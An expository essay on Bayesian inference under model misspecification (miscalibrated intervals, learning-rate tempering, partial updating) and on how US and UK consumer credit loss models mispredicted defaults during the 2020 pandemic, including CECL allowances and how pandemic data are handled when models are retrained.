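Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that when a model is wrong, its 95% credible intervals do not in general contain the true value 95% of the time. In large samples the posterior is approximately a bell curve centred in the right place, but its width depends on the model's own assumptions. Their example is a learner that assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is σ. After n observations, its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean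 only 67% of the time. This percentage does not improve with more data, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

The stated interval can also be too wide. If σ is 0.5, the stated 95% interval contains the mean more than 99.9% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that intervals can likewise be too narrow or too wide in models that share information between groups, and *Variational bagging* (2025) restates the mismatch in width before proposing a different repair. A wrong model therefore makes stated uncertainty unreliable, but these theorems don't imply that the stated uncertainty is usually too small.

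### A regression that gets worse with correct data

In those theorems the learner at least finds the best hypothesis available to it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a simple case in which Bayesian regression fails to find it at realistic sample sizes. About half of their data points have x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y equal to noise around zero. The other half lie exactly at (0, 0). The learner chooses among polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and assumes that the noise level is the same everywhere. The right answer is the flat line y = 0, which the learner includes among its hypotheses and gives substantial prior probability.

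With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian updating produced a curve that followed the noise. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained it only on the points away from (0, 0), it did very well. Adding the points at (0, 0) made the result worse, even though they lay exactly on the correct line.

The cause is the assumption that every point has equal noise. A curve that bends to fit some of the scattered points leaves less scatter to explain, so it can be paired with a lower noise level, which also fits the points at (0, 0) better. If the curve still passes through (0, 0), those points double the gain in log-likelihood from fitting the noise. The posterior then spreads over many wavy curves that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere. Their combined forecasts are precise near x = 0 and vague elsewhere, which matches the true pattern of noise better than any single hypothesis can, although most of the individual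 curves are poor.

In the main experiment, the outcome depended on 4 of 50 possible predictors, and again about half the points carried no noise. The learner counted as overconfident if its actual squared error exceeded the squared error it predicted. Over 30 runs, ordinary Bayes did well on all measures when the noise was equal across points. When it was not, the learner chose models that were too complex, predicted badly and was overconfident. It recovered only with very large samples, and more slowly with 100 possible predictors than with 50. In one run, after about 90 observations, the blend had outperformed the best single hypothesis by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, under the learner's own assumptions. The data contained strong evidence against the model, but Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses in the model.

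Grünwald and van Ommen repair this with a learning rate, η, which reduces the influence of the data:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

When the learning rate η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule, and when η is 0, the learner ignores the data. A rate of one half would cancel the doubled reward for fitting noise, and the SafeBayes algorithm selected about 0.4 in the polynomial example. For each candidate rate, SafeBayes goes through the data in order and predicts each outcome from the earlier ones. It scores the individual hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than their blended prediction, whose good score hides the problem. SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong.

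Grünwald and van Ommen call the set-up "very 'evilly chosen'", and their experiments do not prove that the failure would persist with unlimited data. Milder versions of the set-up produced a smaller version of the same effect. The failure also depends on the goal. Their *Supplementary material* says that ordinary Bayes is fine for someone who wants only the best log score from the blended forecast. The problem arises when someone uses the posterior to choose a curve or to judge how large the errors will be.

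A smaller learning rate can also correct the width of an interval. In the example with σ = 2, setting η to 1/4 counts each observation as a quarter of one and doubles the width of the interval, which is the correction needed. But the right rate depends on the true distribution of the data, which is unknown. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared four ways to choose the rate from data. All four worked in some of their examples, but in others the model was too wrong for any of them to work. The method that most reliably produced intervals with the stated coverage tunes the rate for that purpose by refitting the model on resampled data. Such methods are slow for complex models, and Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*,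 found them impractical for a model of how word meanings change over time. They proposed a quicker method that improved predictions in all their examples, but they warn that it won't work everywhere.

### Partial updating

A learning rate η changes how fast a posterior concentrates on the least bad hypothesis, but not which hypothesis that is. With η = 0.1, the lender who considers only rates of 1% and 4% needs 100,000 loans instead of 10,000 to reach odds of 36 billion to one on the wrong rate.

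Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a different kind of caution, which psychologists proposed in the 1960s to describe how people react to evidence:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

The learner calculates the full Bayesian answer but moves its beliefs only a fraction γ of the way towards it. Bervoets and colleagues prove that if γ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1/n, the learner's forecasts converge to those of the best blend of its hypotheses. The lender would end up with two thirds of its belief in 1% and one third in 4%, so it would correctly forecast 2%, while a full Bayesian would forecast 1%.

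Their own example has three possible outcomes and three candidate processes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Process B | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Process C | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Truth | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each candidate is equally far from the truth, and an equal mixture of the three matches it exactly. A full Bayesian who starts with equal beliefs therefore makes perfect forecasts at first, but they get worse with updating. Every time outcome 1 occurs, the odds of A against each of the others halve, and outcomes 2 and 3 do the same to B and C. After 3,000 observations, counts of 980, 1,000 and 1,020 would be ordinary, and they give odds of 2²⁰, or about a million to one, for A over B, and even higher odds for A over C. The Bayesian now gives outcome 1 a probability of 20% instead of 33%. As the counts drift, the favourite changes and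 the posterior never settles, as Berk warned.

Suppose instead that the learner's belief in A has reached 0.6, with 0.2 each in B and C. Its forecast for outcome 1 is 28%, which is too low. A full update would lower the belief in A to 0.43 if outcome 1 occurs and raise it to 0.67 otherwise. The average result is 0.587, slightly closer to one third, but each update moves the belief much further than this average change. With γ = 0.01, the belief moves only to 0.598 or 0.601. Over many of these small updates, the random variation largely cancels and the average changes add up, so the beliefs return to one third each.

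Tempering Bayes' rule with a learning rate provides no such pull, because it still scores each candidate on its own record, whatever the learner currently believes. With a constant rate of 0.1, odds of a million to one require a gap of 200 between the counts instead of 20, which typically takes 100 times as many observations, but the beliefs still become extreme. If the rate falls as 1/n, the beliefs settle, but at a point that depends on the chance order of the early outcomes. Under partial updating, by contrast, a candidate gains weight on average when it favours outcomes to which the current blend assigns too little probability, so the blend improves.

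Better forecasts do not always mean better knowledge of which hypothesis is true. Bervoets and colleagues give an example in which a signal occurs with probability 2/3 in the true state of the world and 1/3 in the other. Partial updating helps when the model is badly wrong about the evidence. If the learner has the signal backwards and assumes probabilities of 1/10 and 9/10, a full Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while a partial updater ends with a belief of 7/24 in the right one. But partial updating hurts when the model is wrong only in degree. If the learner exaggerates the difference and assumes 9/10 and 1/10, the full Bayesian becomes certain of the right state, while the partial updater's belief in it stops at 17/24.

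### What carries over to a changing world

Most of this theory assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a jump in the mean breaks that assumption. The assumption underlies Kleijn and van der Vaart's main results, Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, and Bervoets and colleagues' theorems.

The mechanism behind Berk's result still applies after a shift, because log odds are a sum over all the data whether or not the distribution is stable. The posterior gathers around the hypothesis that best fits the pooled history. This is why the learner in the first example reached 0.5, a value the mean never had. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, prove a related result for a learner whose actions affect what it observes, as a lender's approvals do. Its beliefs come to fit the outcomes of all its past actions, weighted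 by how often it took each one, including actions it has since abandoned. In their setting each action always has the same distribution of consequences, so a change in the learner's actions resembles covariate shift more than concept shift.

The remedies work less well for a mean that jumps. If the learner in that example uses a learning rate of 1/4, its estimate after 100 new observations is still 0.09, because the rate discounts old and new data equally. Its stated error doubles to 0.06, so the true mean is 15 stated errors away instead of 30. A forgetting factor works better because it discounts older data more.

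Partial updating with shrinking weights also adapts slowly after a shift. With γ = 1/n, a learner with 1,000 observations moves only a thousandth of the way towards each new Bayesian answer, much like the plain average. A constant γ keeps the learner responsive, but its beliefs may then fluctuate forever, even in a stable world. It can also get stuck if one candidate has been exactly right for a long time, because the others will have almost no probability left.

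### A Bayesian who allows for change

One could attribute the errors in all of these examples to the hypotheses rather than to Bayes' rule. The lender's error disappears once 2% is on the list of possible default rates. Bervoets and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considers every mixture of the candidates, with a suitable prior, learns the same thing as their partial updater. Grünwald and van Ommen show that using a small enough learning rate amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating with a different, correct model. But that model contains the unknown true distribution, so nobody could write it down beforehand.

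The reply is persuasive for the jumping mean. Suppose the learner knows that the mean starts at 0 and assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to a jump to 1 at each observation. Once the mean has jumped, each new observation adds 0.5 on average to the log odds of a jump. The log odds start at −6.9, for prior odds of 1 to 1,000, so about 14 observations bring the odds to even. The learner that rules out change needs 249,000 observations before the true mean is within two stated errors of its estimate. Process noise in a Kalman filter also allows for change, though less specifically, and change-point models develop the idea further.

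The protection covers only changes that the learner has allowed for. If the mean falls to −1, the same learner still compares only 0 and 1. Because 0 fits better, it assigns more and more probability to no change as observations accumulate. Wu and Martin mention a more general solution, which is to use a model so broad that it can hardly be wrong. They consider this overkill when the analyst needs only one or two quantities, because such models are hard to compute and need more data. Bayesian neural networks are much more flexible than any model in these examples, but they too usually assume that one fixed relation produced all their training data.

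The reply therefore seems right about the source of the error, but it is of limited use to someone who must choose the hypotheses in advance. A lender whose records cover only ordinary recessions has little reason to include a hypothesis in which unemployment rises and defaults fall.

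## Consumer credit models in the 2020 pandemic

In the United States in 2020, defaults fell even though the unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March to above 14% in April, its highest level since the Great Depression. Credit scores improved over the following months, so borrowers appeared safer, while the models that banks use to forecast loan losses predicted a surge in defaults that never came.

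### Scores and loss forecasts

The Equifax Risk Score, used in several of the studies below, ranks borrowers by their estimated likelihood of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 24 months. Its formula is secret, but scores of this type depend on the borrower's own credit record: payment history, balances, the share of card limits in use, and the number and type of loans. Someone who loses a job keeps the same score until they miss a payment or run up more debt.

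A loss forecast estimates a level, such as the share of this year's car loans that will default by a given date. The usual model combines the loans' risk characteristics with an economic forecast, especially of unemployment. Banks had just become more dependent on such models because of a new US accounting standard called Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL), which requires a bank to set aside money for a loan's expected lifetime losses as soon as it makes the loan. The previous rule covered only losses that were already probable. For most companies that file with the US securities regulator, CECL took effect after 15 December 2019, about three months before the lockdowns.

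Unemployment therefore entered the loss forecasts directly, but it could affect scores only through what borrowers did with their debts.

### Why scores rose

Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, measured the rise in credit scores for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They used the Consumer Credit Panel, an anonymous 5% sample of Americans with credit records, and gave each household the average of its two highest scores. After staying close to 712 since September 2018, the mean household score rose by almost seven points in six months, and the lowest scores rose most.

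| Household credit score | March 2020 | September 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 535 | 551 | +16 |
| 25th percentile | 650 | 659 | +9 |
| Median | 733 | 738.5 | +5.5 |
| 75th percentile | 792 | 795 | +3 |
| 95th percentile | 824.5 | 825 | +0.5 |
| Mean | 712.5 | 719.0 | +6.5 |

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, scores took three years to improve by as much.

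The Boston researchers think lower card use was the main cause of the rise in scores. They compared the change in each household's score between March and June with the changes in its debts, one type of loan at a time. Changes in card debt explained 20–25% of the variation in score changes, while mortgages, car loans and consumer finance loans explained 2–5% each. A 10-percentage-point fall in the share of card limits in use went with a 9-point rise in the score. Card use fell most among households with low scores, by about 5 percentage points in the lowest quarter and hardly at all in the highest. The researchers roughly calculate that the fall in card use accounts for about 30% of the rise in scores among the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40–45% among the rest.

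Card use can fall because people spend less or because they repay more. Spending by low-income households dropped by 29% at the start of the pandemic but was back to its January level by the end of June. Card balances among people with low credit scores were still falling then, and Kowalik and colleagues infer that government payments helped poorer households pay down their cards. High-income households were still spending 12.5% less than in January, so the lockdowns alone may explain the fall in their card use.

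In *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, Federal Reserve Board economists Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) instead attribute most of the improvement to forbearance. The CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year, and the government automatically put the student loans it held into forbearance. Lenders had to report these accounts as "current", although they might ordinarily have reported them as past due. Among the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers, delinquency rates fell on every type of debt, but most on mortgages and student loans, the two types for which the law required forbearance.

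Kowalik and colleagues tested this explanation on mortgages. A household that missed its first quarter of mortgage payments lost 11 to 14 points in 2019, but only about one point under forbearance in 2020. Forbearance therefore spared each of these households 10 to 13 points, but they made up fewer than 2% of all households. Without forbearance, the mean would have risen by 4.14 points between March and June instead of 4.4.

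That arithmetic seems convincing for mortgages, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the Boston paper leaves out student loans. Forbearance on federal student loans was automatic, so it reached far more people than those who asked for it. Goodman and colleagues add that some loans were already delinquent when they entered forbearance and still seem to have become "current" on the record. A borrower's score could rise a good deal when an old delinquency disappears, and the mortgage test misses this effect because it covers only households that were up to date in March. The Board paper relies on the timing and pattern of the changes and doesn't estimate how many points forbearance added. It also lists lower card use as a likely contributor.

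Some of the rise needs neither explanation, because some households with very low scores in any given month are at a temporary low point and would recover anyway. The lowest-scoring 25% of households gained 14.6 points in the second quarter of 2020, but the equivalent group had gained 7.0 points in the same period of 2019.

The dispute matters because the two causes correspond to different kinds of shift. If people owed less on their cards and low card use still indicated the same risk, a higher score was the right response to a covariate shift. If "current" now included people who had stopped paying, the same record implied a different risk, which is a concept shift. Both papers acknowledge that this happened to borrowers in forbearance, and Goodman and colleagues warn that payment history had probably become a less reliable signal. Neither paper measured whether borrowers later defaulted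 more often than their new scores implied, so the evidence explains why the scores moved but not how misleading they were. In the short run, the scores moved in the right direction, since defaults were falling.

Lenders do not seem to have fully trusted the higher scores. According to Goodman and colleagues, the success rate of low-scoring applicants for new credit fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low. Applications also fell, so weak demand is part of the reason borrowing stayed flat.

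### A default forecast with the economy known in advance

A loss forecast can be wrong because the economic forecast it uses is wrong, or because the model is wrong about how defaults vary with the economy. Both happened in 2020. In a long-running survey of professional forecasters, the average year-ahead unemployment forecast was off by as much as 9 percentage points, compared with 4 in the Great Recession of 2007–09.

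In *Model Risk Under CECL*, a study of car loans for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Canals-Cerdá (2026) separated errors in the economic forecast from errors in the models by giving the models the unemployment rates that actually occurred. Any remaining error had to come from the models themselves.

The data came from the same credit panel and covered car loans that banks and credit unions made from 2001 to 2022. Credit records do not show how much a lender recovers by selling a repossessed car, so Canals-Cerdá forecast defaults rather than dollar losses.

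Canals-Cerdá next divided the loans into segments of similar risk using a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits cases by simple tests, such as whether the borrower's credit score is above a certain value. The tree used credit score and loan size to predict default within two years. Adding levels of splits, up to 23, kept improving predictions for the loans used to build the trees, but predictions for held-out loans improved little after three levels. Three levels of two-way splits give 2³ = 8 segments.

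Within each segment, the model treats the number of defaults as a random count:

defaults ~ Poisson(N × p)

Here N is the number of loans and p is the probability of default. The Poisson distribution is a good approximation when there are many loans and each defaults independently with the same small probability. In the preferred version, p depends on the unemployment rate in the borrower's state and on how much that rate has changed over six months, with both effects estimated separately for each segment. Fitting the model requires only the counts for each segment, state and period, so it can be done in minutes however many loans a bank has.

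Canals-Cerdá then compared three forecasts of the share of new loans that would default within nine quarters:

- a model with unemployment, fitted to loans made in 2001–17
- a model without unemployment, fitted to the same loans
- a model with unemployment, fitted to loans made in 2001–20

The first model fitted well for loans made up to 2018. For later loans, whose first nine quarters extended into the pandemic, it forecast a sharp increase in defaults that did not happen. The model without unemployment forecast no surge and was much closer to the actual outcome. Adding loans from 2018–20 to the first model's data produced nearly the same forecast as removing unemployment.

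The segments ranked borrowers by risk about equally well throughout the period. Canals-Cerdá calculated how well the eight segments separated defaulters from other borrowers for each year's loans from 2001 to 2020, and the AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. It was lowest, though only slightly, for loans made in 2006–09 and in 2020. As in the invented lender's concept shift, the ranking stayed accurate but the predicted level of risk did not. The test slightly favors the segments, because the sample used to build the tree included loans from all of those years. A stricter test would have built the tree on older loans alone.

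The model without unemployment came close in 2020 because government support roughly cancelled the effect of job losses. Its forecasts could change only with the risk characteristics of each year's borrowers, so it would not have forecast a surge in defaults whatever happened to the economy. With less support, it would have forecast too few defaults.

A bank setting its allowance in the spring of 2020 could not have fitted the corrected model with unemployment. The model needed nine quarters of repayments on loans made as late as 2020, and those were not complete until 2022. The bank could have dropped unemployment from its model instead. The result shows where the error lay and that it could be fixed once the later data were available.

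Canals-Cerdá repeated the comparison on credit cards with much cruder tools, using simple linear regressions to forecast charge-offs a year ahead from public quarterly data on the 100 largest banks. One version used only recent delinquencies and charge-offs, and the other added unemployment. After fitting to data up to 2019, the version without unemployment predicted charge-offs during the pandemic much more accurately. This check used different loans, a different outcome and a different kind of model, so the car loan result is less likely to depend on some detail of the eight segments. However, both tests concern the same event, so they provide only one example of a regime change.

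### How the link between unemployment and default weakened

Even when a model is given the true unemployment rate, that rate may lie outside the range of its training data. Most state unemployment rates were between 3% and 7% from 2001 to 2007, and between 6% and 12% from 2009 to 2011. In the first half of 2020 they ranged from 2.2% to 28.5%, with the highest in Nevada in April. At such high rates, a model could overshoot just because it extrapolated its old curve too far, even if the true relation had not changed. Canals-Cerdá's comparison can't distinguish this error from a real concept shift.

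*Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer* (Flamang and Kancherla, 2022) provides better evidence by comparing counties within the same state and month. Before the pandemic, counties with more unemployment had clearly higher delinquency rates. By March 2021, this relation was 50% weaker for car loans and 66% weaker for credit cards than in January 2017.

Flamang and Kancherla attribute almost all of the drop to larger unemployment benefits. The federal government added $600 a week at first, and many low- and middle-wage workers received more in benefits than their jobs had paid. It also extended benefits to people who would not normally qualify, such as independent contractors. In 2021, 26 states withdrew from the federal programmes before they were due to end in September. After benefits ended, the link between unemployment and delinquency strengthened by about as much as it had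 weakened. An error in the shape of an old curve would not explain why the link recovered. The main doubt is whether the states that withdrew early differed in other ways that affected repayment. They argue that the governors of these states acted for ideological reasons, not because of local financial conditions.

Fritsch and Prescott (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, show the size of the resulting forecast error most clearly in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*. They followed about 296,000 car loans between 2000 and 2025, including loans from the finance companies that lend to riskier borrowers. Their model estimates a loan's chance of moving between four states over half a year: up to date, delinquent, in default, or closed without default. They too assumed the path of the economy was known. Estimated on data up to December 2019, the model overstated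 defaults in 2020 and 2021 by about one percentage point, or 25%, which implies a forecast of roughly 5% and an outcome of roughly 4%.

The model uses the change in unemployment over the previous year, and each additional percentage point multiplies the odds of default by a constant. On data from 2000 to 2019, this multiplier was 1.089, so a 10-point rise in unemployment multiplies the forecast odds by 1.089¹⁰, or about 2.3. The overshoot over two years was much smaller because the spike in unemployment was short. When pandemic data were included in the estimates, the multiplier fell to about 1.03, and the same 10-point rise would increase the odds by only about a third.

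Even an error of one percentage point in the forecast default rate is far larger than chance alone would explain. In a Poisson model like Canals-Cerdá's, a forecast of 5,000 defaults among 100,000 loans has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. If 4,000 borrowers default, the forecast is about 14 standard deviations too high. The standard deviation accounts for chance in which borrowers default, but not for a change in how unemployment affects all of them. A bank that treated it as the full uncertainty would have been badly overconfident.

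Fritsch and Prescott also checked whether forbearance or a change in borrowers could explain the error. Forecasts for loans that never entered forbearance were almost identical to those for all loans. This is limited evidence, because it doesn't compare the forecasts with outcomes. Still, Kowalik and colleagues found that only about 1% of households with car loans had stopped paying while remaining "current" in September 2020, so forbearance was probably a minor factor for these loans. Changes in the mix of borrowers explained less than a fifth of the change in predicted default rates between 2019 and 2021.

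Fritsch and Prescott removed about two thirds of the error by re-estimating the model with data up to June 2020. Roughly half of this improvement came from the new estimate of unemployment's effect and half from changes in the model's other estimates. This repair was quicker than Canals-Cerdá's because it required only one more half-year of data, but it still came after the first shock.

Their conclusion that the link has nearly vanished for good seems less secure. Their estimated effect stays low up to 2025, whereas Flamang and Kancherla found that the relation recovered once benefits ended. The two findings may be compatible, because Fritsch and Prescott refit their model each time to all the data since 2000. The extreme months of 2020 therefore continue to lower the estimate, much as old observations slowed the learner with a jumping mean. When they added a separate term for 2020 and 2021,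 the effect settled only slightly higher. But such a term changes the general level of defaults in those years and leaves most of their influence on the slope.

The errors also differed between groups of borrowers. They were largest in percentage points for the riskiest borrowers, but largest relative to actual defaults for the safest, who seldom default. Canals-Cerdá found the same relative pattern across the eight segments. A lender that checked only the total could therefore miss the group with the largest relative error.

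### The opposite error in the Great Recession

The events of 2020 are not a good reason to leave the economy out of loss models. In the Great Recession, defaults rose with unemployment, and the models that failed were those trained on too little data from downturns.

Canals-Cerdá also ran the car loan model on that period, again with the true unemployment rates. When the model was fitted to loans made in 2001–05, it forecast defaults well in good conditions but predicted far too few in the recession. Unemployment had been low for almost all of the time covered by these loans, so the data contained little information about how high unemployment affects defaults. Adding loans from 2006 and 2007 improved the forecasts greatly, and adding those from 2008 improved them a little more. As with the pandemic, the better models used data that forecasters would not have had at the time, because nine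 quarters of repayments on loans from late 2007 run into 2010.

Credit card models made the same kind of error. Canals-Cerdá and Kerr, in *Forecasting credit card portfolio losses in the Great Recession*, found that models estimated on pre-2007 data severely underpredicted losses in some segments, even though the data included the mild recession of 2001. The forecasts were worst for prime borrowers, those with good credit. Calem, Jagtiani and Mester, in *Bankcard performance during the Great Recession*, fitted default models to consumer records from 2000 to 2008. The models matched those records very well but failed to predict defaults in the recession.

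Canals-Cerdá and Kerr forecast losses more accurately when they let the effect of economic conditions vary with the characteristics of the account. In Canals-Cerdá's later check on credit cards, the version of the model that included unemployment adjusted more quickly to the Great Recession than the version without it, and fitted slightly better in normal times.

The recession then became part of the training data. The loans from 2001–17 used to fit the model included one severe downturn, in which unemployment and defaults were both high, and in 2020 the model applied that relation to a downturn with far more support for households. The added data had corrected the first error but contributed to the second. The version without unemployment was better in one crisis and worse in the other, so on this record neither version is safer in general. The evidence here is also mixed on whether simpler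 models do better after a shift. When Fritsch and Prescott tried a simpler model that ignored early repayment and recovery from delinquency, it overstated pandemic defaults by 34%, compared with 24% for their own.

### Repairing a model without dropping the economy

Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, looked for a model that would work in both crises. Using monthly account records from the largest American card banks for 2008 to 2018, they built models of the type large banks typically use and applied them to 2019–21. Two changes significantly reduced the pandemic errors.

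One response was to add measures of the economy beyond the labour market, which had supplied the main economic inputs to many banks' models. This could help because unemployment is normally a proxy for lost income, but in 2020 benefits replaced much or all of what unemployed people had earned. In *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, deRitis (2020) reported in August 2020 that forecasts of a large rise in defaults had so far proved false, and that credit modelling teams across the country were rebuilding their models and learning to consider other income variables.

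The other change made the models respond to sustained movements in the economy rather than temporary ones. Unemployment jumped by about 10 percentage points in a single month, then fell by about a point a month at first and was below 4% by the end of 2021. An input that averages over a longer period has a much lower peak. Such a model could be slow to react when a downturn lasts, but Sengupta and Wheeler report no significant loss of accuracy before the pandemic, including in the Great Recession.

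This is a more attractive repair than removing the economic variables, because it keeps the information that mattered in 2008. But Sengupta and Wheeler chose both changes after the pandemic, when they knew what had gone wrong. Their results show that one model can fit two very different crises. That model probably would not have been the obvious choice in 2019, and a third crisis might break the link between income and default in some other way. For instance, a long recession with generous support at first and none later would test both changes.

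### Loss allowances and manual adjustments

A bank's published accounts show how it used its forecasts. The loss allowance is the amount the bank expects to lose, and charge-offs are the loans it has given up on. In the Great Recession, charge-offs rose earlier and faster than allowances, which did not peak until early 2010. That delay was one reason for replacing the old accounting rule.

In 2020 the order reversed, with allowances rising steeply in the first half of the year while charge-offs fell from already record lows. Canals-Cerdá reports that the resulting gap was unprecedented. Becnel (2021), in *Credit Card Delinquencies Decline and Defaults Remain Resistant to the Pandemic*, written for the US bank regulator, notes that card delinquencies fell in 2020, unlike in past recessions, and points to federal relief and forbearance as reasons.

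Because some banks had not yet adopted CECL, Canals-Cerdá could compare the two accounting rules. Switching to CECL raised allowances by about 30% on average. Adopters then increased their allowances faster and by much more than other banks. Their allowances peaked in the second quarter of 2020, a quarter before those of other banks. This fits the idea that forecast errors affect allowances more under a rule based on forecasts. But the early adopters included the largest and most complex banks, so the rule may not be the only cause. The gap also reflects bad unemployment forecasts and the caution of the people who set the final figure, not just model error.

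Large American banks relied heavily on "overlays", adjustments that managers make to a model's output by judgement. Canals-Cerdá found this in the annual reports and earnings calls of 10 banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets and a large consumer business. The banks also described their historical data as less reliable. One practical reason for using overlays was that the unemployment rate had risen by about 10 points in a month, whereas validating a bank's most important models takes 12 weeks on average in the United States, according to an industry report that Canals-Cerdá cites.

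Bank managers could see that government relief was reducing delinquencies, but they mostly did not lower the loss forecasts to a realistic level. They did not know how long the support would last and feared that it was only postponing losses, so they often declined to count its full benefit. Losses turned out lower than they had expected. This account relies on the public explanations of 10 large banks, which may make the decisions sound more orderly than they were, and these banks cannot represent the whole industry.

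*From one extreme to another*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes how models that had led banks to set aside too much money in 2020 produced figures that lenders judged too low once economies recovered. Managers again adjusted the results by hand, this time to keep more money in reserve. One possible cause is that many of these models respond to the change in the unemployment rate as well as its level. A year after the spike, that change was strongly negative, so such a model would forecast unusually few defaults. But lenders' judgements can't establish that the low forecasts were wrong. Managers had been too cautious the year before, so some of the models may have been more accurate than the adjustments.

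The excess allowances temporarily reduced banks' reported profits, but banks released much of the money in 2021. Canals-Cerdá cites research by Loudis and colleagues that found no significant evidence that CECL directly affected lending during the pandemic, although regulators had temporarily softened the rules. Underpredicting losses is the more dangerous mistake for a bank, and in the Great Recession it left lenders short of reserves when the losses arrived.

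### A survey of British banks

Most of the evidence so far concerns conventional statistical models. In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed banks about machine learning specifically. About 35% of those that replied said the pandemic had made their models perform worse, while 8% reported an improvement (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*).

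The survey covered 26 banks, so these percentages correspond to about nine and two banks respectively. The 26 banks held around 88% of all UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). But participation was voluntary, the banks assessed themselves, and the answers distinguished only between small and large effects. The Bank of England says more research is needed to judge how much the affected models mattered.

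The figure is also weak evidence about lending. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reproduces the questions, and the one about performance covered all of a bank's existing machine learning and data science, which includes systems for detecting money laundering and answering customers. In August 2020, few loans made since the lockdowns could have gone through a full default period, so a bank could hardly have known how well its newest credit forecasts had done.

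The survey also had no question about whether simpler models had coped better. Bholat and colleagues suggest that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance forced banks to recalibrate traditional models too. Half of the banks surveyed said the pandemic had made machine learning and data science more important to their future operations, and none said it had made them less important.

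## Retraining credit models on pandemic data

Lenders that rebuilt their default models after 2020 had to decide how to handle the records from 2020 and 2021. These were the newest records available, but temporary support had held defaults down. A model trained on them may predict low default rates for similar borrowers even after the support ends. Leaving them out avoids this problem, but the model would still reflect the conditions of 2019.

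### What a mixed sample teaches

Suppose the hypothetical lender's two groups of borrowers default at 2% and 10% in ordinary times and at 1% and 4% under emergency relief. The lender retrains its two-number rule on equal numbers of loans from both periods, with the usual 80/20 split between the groups.

| Training data | Forecast, low use / high use | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years only | 2% / 10% | 3.6% |
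| Equal mix of both | 1.5% / 7% | 2.6% |
| Relief period only | 1% / 4% | 1.6% |

The mixed forecast of 2.6% is one percentage point too high during relief and one point too low after it ends. Like the fixed-mean learner's estimate of 0.5, it describes conditions that never existed. A model trained only on the relief period does worse once relief ends. A lender that used this model and refused anyone with a forecast above 5% would accept every high-use borrower, and 10% of them would default.

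Real pandemic records had a further problem, because lenders made far fewer car loans to people with the lowest credit scores. The Federal Reserve (2022) estimated that these missing loans explain up to 30% of the fall in car loan delinquency between December 2019 and June 2021. A model trained on the remaining loans has too little data on the borrowers whose risk is most important to estimate.

The meaning of "default" also changed during the pandemic. A mortgage dataset may count payments skipped under forbearance as delinquency, even when the borrower's credit file lists the loan as current. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) warns that its measure of default, 90 days of missed payments, does not mean the same thing in this period. Codes for forbearance and similar arrangements appear in the early payment records of 7.2% of the mortgages in its data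 from the first quarter of 2020, but in about 0.5% of those from 2021.

### Exclude, include or adjust

In *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, Breeden (2025) reports that many lenders dropped the data from 2020 and 2021 altogether, others kept them unchanged, and some made ad hoc adjustments such as giving pandemic loans less weight. Some of the people who check banks' models insisted on one treatment, while others left the choice to the developer.

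The Federal Reserve faced the same choice in its annual stress test, which estimates what large banks would lose in a severe recession. The Fed's *Modeled Loss Rates* for the 2021 test include special adjustments for the pandemic. The credit card model in the 2025 test still used no data from 2020 or later, only because the Fed had not re-estimated it.

In the Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025), the card model would use data up to June 2023, with an extra term for the pandemic. In simplified form:

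log-odds of default = other terms + b × ΔU + c × D × ΔU

Here ΔU is the change in unemployment, and D is 1 during the pandemic and 0 otherwise. The effect of unemployment is b in ordinary times and b + c in the pandemic, so the pandemic data can improve the model's other estimates without pulling b towards zero. Fritsch and Prescott added a term to their car loan model that changed only the overall level of defaults, so the pandemic data could still distort the slope. The Fed says that without its new term the card model would lose much of its sensitivity to unemployment, which would defeat the purpose of a stress test.

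The same proposal treats other loans differently. To estimate how long a lender takes to sell a home after a default, it uses only data from 2005–2019, because pandemic bans on foreclosure made sales take longer. For corporate loans, it keeps the pandemic data but drops unemployment and economic output, whose estimated effects become unstable and sometimes counterintuitive when those years are included. It replaces them with the extra interest that investors demand on medium-grade corporate bonds.

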